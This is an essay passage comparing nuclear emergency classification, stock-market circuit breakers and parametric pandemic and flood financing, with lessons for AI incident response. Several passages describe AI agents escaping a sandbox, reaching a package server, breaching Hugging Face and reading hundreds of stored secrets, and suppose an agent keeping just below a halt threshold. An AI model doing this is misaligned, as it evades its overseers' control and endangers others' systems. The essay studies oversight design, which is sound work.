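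A study that the NRC began with Sandia National Laboratories in 2004 found that sheltering and staged evacuation can protect people better than evacuating in all directions. In a staged evacuation, the people closest to the plant leave while others wait indoors, which keeps the roads clear. The NRC's draft guidance then included staged evacuation as a possible first action at a general emergency, and the NRC planned a separate decision path for accidents that develop very fast. The final version, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2011), replaced guidance from 1996.

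### Who declares, and who checks

The Emergency Director makes the declaration. The shift manager in the control room normally fills this role at first, and may have other critical work and little help. A more senior manager takes over once the emergency centres are staffed. Federal planning criteria from 1980 require someone on shift at all times who can start emergency actions immediately and unilaterally, so nobody at company headquarters has to approve the declaration first.

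The director can't overrule the written levels either. If the plant has met one, the director has to declare the corresponding class, even if the event is already over. But the director can use judgement to declare an emergency that no written level covers, as long as the situation fits the definition of a class, and should treat a level as met if the plant is about to reach it. If nobody can tell whether a barrier is intact, the director should consider counting it as potentially lost. As with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, whoever thinks things are fine then has to prove it.

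The director can only make recommendations for the area outside the site. State and local authorities decide whether to alert the public, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* notes that state response directors can extend protective actions beyond the planning zones.

Every two years, each plant exercises its emergency plan, and state and local authorities exercise theirs. The NRC has long scored operators on the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations that staff got right and on time over the previous two years. If the score falls below 90 percent, the NRC watches the plant more closely. The operator must also formally critique each exercise and correct the weaknesses it finds. If an exercise doesn't show that the plan would protect the public, the NRC can require another one.

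The regulations require varied scenarios to keep participants from simply learning the expected answer. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an armed attack, an accident that escalates rapidly, and an accident with a release too small to require protecting the public. The small release is included because staff who only rehearse disasters might learn to declare the highest class every time.

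The lower classes also limit the harm from false alarms. An unnecessary evacuation can kill people, but declaring an unusual event when there was no need to takes up only some staff time. US power reactors declared seven unusual events in 2020, and the NRC judged that two of them would probably not have needed a declaration under the newer scheme.

### What Three Mile Island changed

Much of this system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the cooling system held too much water. The plant's computer printed question marks for core temperatures above 700 °F, and staff did not believe the much higher readings that technicians took by hand.

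Staff at Three Mile Island declared a site emergency almost three hours after the accident began and a general emergency about half an hour later, when the core was already badly damaged. Two days after that, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left the area.

Most of the delay came from interpreting signs that were already there. Action levels help because engineers work out before an emergency what a core temperature of 1,200 °F means. The NRC issued its first guidance on them in 1979.

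The accident also changed what an operator needed to keep a licence. Under the rule the NRC adopted in 1980, no new plant could get an operating licence unless the on-site and off-site emergency plans together gave reasonable assurance that the public would be protected. If the NRC found serious deficiencies at a running plant, the operator had four months to correct them before the NRC would decide whether to shut the plant down. The rule is also an if-then commitment, but the regulator enforces it, and the operator can't rewrite it when a shutdown looks expensive.

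The NRC took much longer to require plants to classify an event within 15 minutes. The limit began as an expectation, and the NRC wrote it into the regulations only in 2011.

### Where the plans broke at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami larger than the designers had allowed for flooded the emergency power supplies of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactor cores were badly damaged over the following days. Japan had its own emergency rules, so the accident did not directly test the US ones, but the two countries shared several of the assumptions that failed.

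The flood disabled many of the instruments as well as the cooling. Staff restored some readings with car batteries, but at one reactor the restored gauge showed water above the fuel when the core was exposed. At 16:45, the operator told the government that it couldn't confirm that cooling water was reaching two of the reactors. The government declared a nuclear emergency more than two hours later, at 19:03. Under the US scheme, the loss of power alone would have required a site area emergency much earlier, without any reading from the core.

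As part of the US response, the NRC ordered plants a year after the accident to install main and backup water-level gauges in their used-fuel pools, each with independent power. Scheme developers then added three action levels that use these gauges.

Japanese officials were supposed to manage the response from an off-site centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake had cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. Staff abandoned it on 15 March. US regulations require an operator whose emergency centre lies within 10 miles of the plant to have a backup between 10 and 25 miles away.

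The evacuation zone grew in steps. Fukushima prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres to leave on the evening of 11 March, and the national government extended this to 3 kilometres half an hour later. It ordered evacuation out to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Each step was a reasonable reaction to worse news, but some families had to move several times.

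The Japanese parliament's investigation commission found in 2012 that at least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes had died by the end of March 2011 because of the Fukushima evacuation. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, although these include people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. Evacuating may still have been right for some people, since doses would have been higher if they had stayed, but moving hospital patients without enough doctors or suitable transport was probably more dangerous than sheltering them for longer.

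US minimum staffing levels assumed an emergency at only one reactor. Fukushima proved that assumption wrong, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* notes. The Hatch plant in Georgia, which has two reactors, needed 26 people on shift and 17 more within an hour. The *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*, from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear campaign group, also criticizes the planning zones. It points out that the NRC's chairman advised Americans within 50 miles of Fukushima to leave, five times the radius for which US plants prepare evacuations. The industry replies that officials can extend the response, but Fukushima suggests that extending a plan during an accident is much harder than carrying out one people have rehearsed.

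### Which conditions hold for an AI developer

The nuclear system depends on known failure paths. Whatever starts an accident, radioactive material from the core has to get through the same three barriers, so engineers can count the barriers that have failed without having foreseen the cause. AI developers have no comparable general list of barriers. A model can help somebody make a weapon in an ordinary conversation, without escaping any containment.

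Emergency levels suit sandboxed agents better, because a written level could name each step of an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had treated the loss of its package server as the loss of one barrier, the discovery of 5 July would have put it in a declared emergency. The tests could not then have resumed on 7 July unless somebody had formally ended the emergency. That person might still have been wrong, but would have had to explain why the barrier was sound again.

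Measurement is a bigger problem. A temperature sensor gives a continuous reading, and engineers know roughly how temperature relates to damage, whereas capability tests give only occasional scores, and people disagree about how those scores relate to harm. Under the nuclear rules, if an action level depends on an analysis, the 15 minutes begin only when the result is available. That is acceptable for a water sample, but evidence about weapons advice can take many months to gather, as Anthropic found. If developers copied this rule, a 15-minute limit on acting on capability tests would achieve little unless they also had to act whenever they couldn't rule the capability out. Security events suit the method much better, because an agent that gains administrator access or reads stored passwords usually leaves a timestamped record.

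Like a plant operator shutting down a reactor, a frontier developer can switch off models on its own machines without asking anybody. It could give an on-call engineer the same unilateral authority as a shift manager, and require that engineer to act whenever the agents met the criteria for an emergency level. But no US regulator licenses frontier models, so a developer whose drills go badly has no licence at risk. And once other people have the weights, the developer can no longer shut down every copy.

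AI has no equivalent yet of the officials a nuclear plant calls in an emergency, although some governments are drafting severity levels for AI incidents. A nuclear operator knows in advance which counties lie within ten miles and has rehearsed with them, but an AI agent with internet access can attack a company anywhere. On 5 July, OpenAI could have declared an emergency within 15 minutes and still not have known to call Hugging Face.

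## Automatic trading halts in financial markets

Circuit breakers on US stock exchanges halt trading automatically once prices have fallen by a set amount, so nobody has to judge during the fall whether it is dangerous. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a written threshold determines the emergency class, but a person still has to declare it.

Exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force found that the disorder itself had acted as a circuit breaker, because the market ran out of buyers. The task force preferred halts designed in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by exchange representatives and advisers from large trading firms.

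### Halting the whole market

The trigger has three levels, based on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls from its close on the previous trading day. The index values below are for 16 March 2020 and come from People's Pundit Daily's *Futures Indicate Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Could Halt Trading* (2020).

| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
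|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2,521.24 | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 2,358.58 | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 2,168.81 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The previous close was about 2,711, so a 7 percent fall of about 190 points, to 2,521, was enough to trigger a Level 1 halt on 16 March. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so the next halt would have come at the Level 2 threshold of 2,358.58. The index came within about 22 points of that threshold. If it had crossed the threshold after 3:25 p.m., trading would have continued unless the index fell to 2,168.81.

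A central data processor calculates the three values before the market opens and checks the index every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index reaches one of these values, the processor sends a message, and the exchanges halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. Options exchanges stop trading too. After 15 minutes, each stock reopens with an auction that matches the waiting buy and sell orders.

In 2020, staff at CME, the separate exchange where futures on the index trade, still halted those futures by hand. Futures are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. The staff halted trading about a minute after each trigger, after hearing the announcement on a shared phone call. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

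### Pausing a single security

A different rule, limit up-limit down, applies to individual securities. It prohibits trades outside a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes. The official investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* gives widths of 5, 10 or 20 percent for most securities, depending on their price and category, and wider bands for the lowest-priced ones.

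Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 and have a 5 percent band, so they can trade between $95 and $105. If the best offer from sellers drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes on every exchange, while all other shares keep trading.

The market-wide breaker compares prices with the previous close, which is fixed for the day, while a stock's band moves with its price. A stock could therefore lose 20 percent over a day in small steps without triggering a trading pause, and the whole market could halt without any stock having left its band.

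### The flash crash of 2010

The bands are a response to the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the main US indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to the *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* of the SEC, the US securities regulator. The market-wide breaker did not halt trading, because its first trigger (Level 1) was then a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9 percent. A 10 percent fall would not have halted trading either, because the rules at the time allowed no Level 1 halt after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

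A much smaller mechanism did take effect at 2:45:28 p.m., when CME's computers paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. They do this when the next trade would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set value. The regulators' final report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers became more interested. Prices stabilized when trading resumed. The market might have turned at that moment anyway, but the timing suggests the pause helped.

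Some securities fell much further than the indices, and a few traded at one cent. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) partly attributes these falls to placeholder quotes, the extremely low bids that some dealers used to meet their duty to quote a buying price. When the serious buyers withdrew, sell orders reached these bids. The exchanges and their self-regulator later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. The SEC banned placeholder quotes after the crash.

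The exchanges then introduced pauses for single stocks and, from 2013, replaced them with the price bands. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that the bands led to fewer pauses than the earlier rule in large, heavily traded securities, but more in the others. The number of cancelled trades, which they used as a measure of obvious errors, did not fall.

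The exchanges also lowered the market-wide triggers to today's levels and moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 was down 8.58 percent at its lowest point in the flash crash, according to an SEC and CFTC (2010) presentation, so the present rules would have halted all trading for 15 minutes, while the pause after which prices recovered lasted five seconds.

### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 7.8 percent below its previous close. The published index fell only 5.2 percent, and the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's explanation that many companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that day, and the index used their Friday closing prices until they did. By 9:35 a.m., trading had opened in only 38 percent of the exchange's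 S&P 500 companies.

The reading that determines whether trading halts was therefore wrong by more than two percentage points at the time of day when it mattered most. The error did little harm in this case, because the fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price five minutes later. A 15-minute halt would have interrupted the recovery.

The price bands, meanwhile, triggered 1,278 pauses that day, according to BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015). Of these, 773 followed a rise and 505 a fall, so more interrupted rebounds than drops. Most were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of investments. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) report that 302 of 1,569 such funds paused at least once. Trading in these funds had surged while other traders withdrew the orders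 that normally absorb such a surge. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least.

Some fund providers blamed the late openings, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. A basket of shares is hard to price when many of them have not begun trading. Trading in one fund of low-volatility shares paused at least five times in half an hour, and three of those pauses began 15 seconds after trading had resumed, the earliest the rule allows. The pauses ended on schedule even though the problem with the price had not been fixed.

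### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended it for the day. The index reached both levels on the first day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell after the first halt because they feared the market would close. The loss grew from 5 to 7 percent in seven minutes of trading.

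On 7 January it took one minute, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. Trading that day lasted 14 minutes, not counting the halt. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

Investors thought the two triggers were too low and too close together. The US had made much the same mistake. In October 1997, its circuit breaker halted trading after a 4.5 percent fall in the Dow. The market reopened half an hour later, was down about 7 percent within 24 minutes, and closed for the day. The exchanges concluded that having the triggers so close together might have added to the selling, and the following year they moved them to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the present US system, the index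 has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to reach the next trigger, and 13 to close the market, whereas in China it had to fall only two more to reach the second trigger.

### March 2020

The current US circuit breaker first halted trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It did so four times in eight trading days, each time at Level 1.

| Date | Time of the trigger | Lowest point of the day | Close |
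|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt procedure worked on all four days. The shared phone call was open before the index reached the trigger, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group attributes the quickest reopening, on 18 March, partly to practice, since the exchanges and trading firms had already been through three halts. Exchanges also rehearse in tests that the data processors run four times a year, and each exchange has to take part in at least two.

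It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The working group found that prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility was higher immediately after reopening, but that the halts increased trading and attracted buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. The market fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the trigger. These declines don't necessarily mean the halts failed, because a circuit breaker is meant to slow a fall and give buyers time to appear, and the pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth less. Hui Chen, an economist at MIT, saw the pandemic's effect on share values as a reason to question how often trading was halted. MIT Sloan quotes him asking whether it was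 necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

### The magnet effect

The rush to sell in China is an example of what economists call the magnet effect. A trader who wants to sell today and fears that the market will shut has a reason to sell at once, even at a poor price. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes prices down to the level that triggers the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam examined this problem in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes how traders behave the same way near the daily limits that Chinese exchanges set for single stocks, protecting themselves with aggressive orders that cause wide price swings and heavy trading.

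Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices become much more volatile as they approach the trigger, and trading increases sharply. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that the breaker itself makes the price more likely to reach the trigger.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the index is x percentage points above a trigger and follows a random walk with no trend, with a standard deviation of s points over the rest of the day. The probability that it will touch the trigger before the close is about

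2Φ(−x/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 3, the probability is 50 percent for China's gap of two points and 5 percent for the US gap of six. If fear of a halt raises s to 4, the probabilities become 62 and 13 percent. The magnet effect therefore matters for both designs, but the Chinese one was likely to close the market even without it.

Whether a breaker is worth having despite this depends on why people trade. According to an earlier abstract of Chen's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does harm when it stops them from sharing risk with one another, and it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

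The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed, and much of it concerns limits on single stocks. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research. It cites one study that observed the effect in Korea and another that found prices of US treasury bond futures tended to reverse near the limit. For China's 2016 circuit breaker, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of single-stock limits grew by as much as sixfold as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide trigger. But that result comes from a small group of stocks that rose to their upper limits while the market was collapsing.

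For the US halts of March 2020, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the trigger, a pattern known as the magnet effect. A study by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found instead that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and that it kept falling after each halt.

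These arguments are weaker than they look. The magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt, so price falls after a halt are little evidence for or against it. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was hardly any earlier trading to examine. The only other days to examine are 18 March, when the market approached the trigger slowly, and 11 March, when it nearly reached it. The exchanges were also judging a mechanism they run themselves. But falling markets often keep falling for reasons unrelated to circuit breakers, so a faster fall near the trigger does not prove a magnet effect either. The safest reading is that the effect is real when the triggers are close together and the next one closes the market, and small or absent when they are far apart and the halt is short.

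A halt might also attract prices less if it were tied to volatility instead of a price level, according to a model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

### What an AI circuit breaker would need

Exchanges can automate the halt because hardly anyone disputes the index value that triggers it. The index is public, and its publisher updates it every second. Even so, it was wrong in August 2015, and the working group has since recommended that a separate organisation also calculate it as a backup.

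An unnecessary halt also does little harm. Fifteen minutes is less than 4 percent of the trading day, everyone knows when the halt will end, and trading reopens through an auction. If a halt comes too late, exchanges can undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, as they did in 2010. The breaker rarely trips, since the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. Level 3 is much more disruptive, which is a good reason to set its threshold as high as 20 percent.

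OpenAI's 30-minute rule is something like a circuit breaker, because a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that it is false. The AI Kill Switch Act works differently, since an official would have to decide on each shutdown. By the standards of a stock exchange, the rule's main weakness is that somebody has to judge how serious an alert is. That is why the rule needs the 30 minutes, and OpenAI's staff had misjudged the alert of 27 June.

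Some signs of trouble, however, are almost as clear as a share price. A computer can record whether an agent in a sealed sandbox has reached the open internet, or count the passwords it has read. A circuit breaker could act on these automatically. If OpenAI's credential store had cut off access after the first ten secrets, the agents would have read ten on 19 July instead of 956. Stopping one agent would be like pausing trading in a single security, and OpenAI could restart it with little disruption if the alarm was false. Halting a model that millions of people use is a bigger step, because customers expect it to be available all the time, while investors are used to a market that closes every night.

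A circuit breaker for AI could also have a magnet effect if someone could predict when it would trigger and gain by acting first. For example, a developer might rush to finish a training run before a new limit applied. An AI agent that had worked out what triggers the breaker might also rush, or it might stay below the threshold.

The automatic restart is the part of the market design that fits AI worst. A falling market lacks buyers, and a pause gives them time to arrive, which seems to have taken five seconds in 2010. When an AI agent breaks out of its sandbox, the developer needs to understand how it got out, and the time that takes can't be set in advance. OpenAI's brief suspension of its tests in early July failed for that reason. A computer could safely start such a halt, but only a person who has found the cause should be able to end it.

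## Pandemic financing that pays when a trigger is met

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), like a stock market's circuit breaker, depended on published figures. Once the figures for an outbreak crossed set values, investors lost part of their capital and the world's poorest countries received it. Insurers call such a rule a parametric trigger. According to Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan's *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (2025), parametric triggers can release money within days or weeks, whereas insurance that waits for proof of losses can take months or years.

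The World Bank created the PEF because money had arrived too slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The cost rose 98-fold in four months, roughly tripling each month on average.

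### Two pools of money

The World Bank announced the PEF in 2016 and sold its first bonds in June 2017. The facility had a cash window and an insurance window. The cash window held donations, beginning with €50 million from Germany, and a steering body could spend them on outbreaks that the insurance didn't cover. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million over three years.

Most of the insurance money came from catastrophe bonds. Investors lend the World Bank money at a high rate of interest and get it back when the bond matures, unless a qualifying outbreak happens first. The rest came from swaps, contracts under which insurers take on the same risk without handing over the money beforehand. The World Bank (2017) and its later *Fact Sheet* (2020) give the terms:

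| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Yearly interest on the bonds, above the interbank rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Share payable for a coronavirus | One sixth | All |

A coronavirus could therefore bring in at most about $196 million, which is a sixth of $275 million plus all $150 million of Class B. A flu pandemic could bring in $275 million. Good Authority's *The World Bank's 2017 pandemic response fund isn't working* (2020) attributes the difference to the designers' fear of another 1918 flu. The coronaviruses they knew, SARS and MERS, had caused much smaller epidemics.

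Donor governments paid $107.2 million in insurance premiums. Germany and Japan funded the premiums at the launch, and Australia later supported the facility. Payouts were for members of the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, and could also go to approved organisations such as WHO and UNICEF. Recipients did not have to repay anything.

### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

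An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 had killed more than 1,800 people a year later, according to Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*. It lasted until 2020, and the insurance window never paid anything for it. A $45 million payment required at least 250 confirmed deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country, but only four people died in Uganda.

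Madhav and colleagues point out that the PEF insured against epidemics that spread across several countries, and argue that the debate should have been about that choice rather than the details of the trigger. They are right about the contract. But by August 2019 the death toll was seven times the threshold, in the kind of country the facility was supposed to help, and a rule requiring deaths in a neighbouring country blocked the payout.

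The cash window did pay out, providing $11.4 million in 2018 for an earlier, smaller Ebola outbreak in the same country and $50 million in 2019 for the large one, slightly more than the $45 million that the insurance had withheld. The money went to WHO and UNICEF within days of the steering body's approval. But the Ebola response used up the cash window, and donors had not refilled it by the end of March 2020, so any money for COVID-19 had to come from the insurance.

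### The COVID-19 payout

For a coronavirus, the main conditions in the World Bank's summary all had to hold at the same time:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in poor and middle-income countries that the World Bank serves |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
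| Confirmation | Confirmed cases make up more than 20 percent of all cases |
| Growth | Cases in the countries the World Bank serves are growing exponentially |

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, calculated the growth rate from WHO's data. It needed figures for two consecutive weeks, so the calculation added about a fortnight to the 12 weeks. For the purposes of the bonds, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China reported it to WHO.

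| Date (2020) | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 84 | The 12-week wait ended |
| 31 March | 91 | Cases first met the growth condition |
| 17 April | 108 | AIR Worldwide reported that the outbreak had met every condition |
| 24 April | 115 | $63.34 million arrived from the swaps |
| 27 April | 118 | The steering body allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 15 May | 136 | $132.51 million arrived from the bonds |
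| 30 September | 274 | The last of the money had reached its recipients |

It took 108 days to meet the trigger conditions and another 166 to finish handing out the money, though critics mostly attacked the 12-week wait before the trigger. Two thirds of the total did not reach the facility's account until the middle of May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, but some countries presumably got their money well before September.

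The contract set the conditions for investors to pay in advance, but the steering body still had to decide how much each country would get. It used population and reported cases, gave extra weight to fragile states, and set a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million per country. Scott, in *The future of pandemic financing*, had warned that counting cases early could leave too little for countries whose outbreaks had barely begun. She also thought countries should agree response plans well beforehand, so that "triggers should trigger action plans as well as finance". African Risk Capacity, an African Union scheme that insures governments against drought, won't sell a country a policy until a technical committee has reviewed its contingency plan. The PEF covered all 76 IDA countries at once without requiring such a plan, and most of them had no plan for spending the money.

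### Slow, complicated and expensive

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". Olga Jonas, another former World Bank economist, objected that it "waits for people to die". Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the prospectus ran to 386 pages. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the growth calculation.

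Defenders of the PEF usually say that it was insurance and did what the policy promised. Euromoney's *The World Bank should care that the public does not understand* makes this case, but faults the World Bank for explaining the bonds so badly. The World Bank has also argued that the money came early for the countries it was meant for, because they had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the trigger was met. The low count is weak evidence of this, because countries that can hardly test report few cases. The cases also came from 59 countries, as Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing*, so the virus had already spread very widely.

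The PEF does look quick next to some of the alternatives. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (Clarke, 2020) reports that the World Bank's Crisis Response Window, an older source of emergency money, had taken an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to make its first payment over the previous decade. The PEF's last payment for COVID-19 arrived on day 274. Clarke was the director of the Centre for Disaster Protection, where Meenan and Scott also worked.

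Defenders also argue that the conditions had to be strict because private investors were putting up the money. Investors who may lose their capital want an objective and legally unambiguous description of when that will happen. This explains why the steering body could not simply declare an emergency, but it doesn't explain the growth condition very well. Meenan doubts that investors asked for that condition, since it made the bonds harder to understand and gave them an excuse to charge more. He thinks it may have been meant to lower the premiums by making a payout less likely. Madhav and colleagues suggest that it was meant to show that an outbreak was still getting worse and the money was still needed, but nobody outside the negotiations knows the actual reason. Meenan adds that COVID-19 might not have met the condition at all if the reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

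Whether the donors got a good deal depends on how else they could have used the premiums. They paid $107.2 million and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, or $1.83 for every dollar of premium. (Clarke puts the premiums at $115 million, which gives $1.70.) If they had put the $107.2 million into the cash window instead, they would have had $89 million less for COVID-19. But the steering body could have spent that cash in January, on any outbreak, and would still have had it if no pandemic had come. If the cost of control triples every month, as it roughly did with Ebola in 2014, $107 million in January is worth far more than $196 million at the end of April.

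That comparison assumes the donors would have paid the money in and left enough of it unspent, which is doubtful because the cash window was empty in March 2020. Clarke's best argument for insurance is that governments can go back on a pledge in the middle of a crisis, while investors have already signed a contract. He attributes the low return to the high risk, since the scientists involved thought one of the insured viruses was quite likely to cause a pandemic within three years. Holders of the Class B bonds lost everything they had lent, which counts against the criticism that the scheme mainly served investors, although by then they had collected more than 30 percent of that amount in interest.

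### Basis risk

Insurers use the term basis risk for the chance that a parametric trigger does not match the actual need. The trigger may fire when there is little damage (a false alarm) or fail to release money when the damage is serious (a miss). The Congolese epidemic was a miss. COVID-19 fit neither case exactly, since the trigger fired but too late for the money to help contain the virus.

Timing can make it hard even to agree on which error has occurred. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus, and an outbreak that infects 40 people. Twenty recover, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later. The policy pays, but the outbreak is already over. Investors may call this a false alarm, while the government can reply that it has a month of bills to settle and still needs to watch for new cases.

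Requiring several conditions at once reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each of the six conditions in the table has a 95 percent chance of being met in time in a real emergency. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all six would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, so the policy would miss about one emergency in four. The real conditions are related, because an outbreak with many deaths usually also has many cases, so the true chance would be higher. *Consider inequality*, written during the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the PEF's insurance criteria.

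A poor country with few laboratories will be slow to confirm deaths, so the places that need the money most may take longest to qualify for it. The prospect of a payout might also lead governments to search harder for cases, which is good for public health but means that insurers have underpriced the risk. In theory, a government close to a threshold might also do less to control the disease, though Madhav and colleagues think half-hearted measures are more plausible than deliberate neglect.

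It is hard to see what published figures could trigger a payout for an AI incident. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and produced no weekly case count, and much of what the public knows about it came from the two companies involved. A fund for such incidents would probably have to work like the PEF's cash window, where a few people with a written mandate can decide to pay and send the money within days. The same authors recommend this approach for crises that triggers miss in general, as long as a detailed playbook sets out what the money is for and who decides.

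### Floods in Bangladesh, July 2020

While the PEF was still distributing its COVID-19 money, the United Nations was testing a much faster design. Severe monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh can be forecast days ahead, so UN agencies and the Red Cross agreed in advance which forecast would release money, how much each agency would get and what each would do. They set this up within two months, according to PreventionWeb's *Flood 2020, trigger analysis*. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan on 26 June 2020, eight days before it was needed.

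The trigger had two steps. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a ten-day forecast on 4 July gave a more than 50 percent chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July. This released $5.2 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund so that agencies could prepare. Less than a week later, the government's water-level forecast met the second condition. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021) reports that the fund released money within four hours, but gives the amount as $2.8 million. WFP's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits* calls it the fastest allocation in the fund's history.

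The World Food Programme (WFP) used its share to send about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response* says the cash came a week before the local flood peak, while WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* says it came up to four days before severe flooding. Either way, it came about 100 days earlier in the course of the flood than WFP's help did in 2019. The whole pilot directly reached 321,715 people, fewer than the 390,000 planned. One lesson the agencies drew was to have supplies in place before the forecast arrives.

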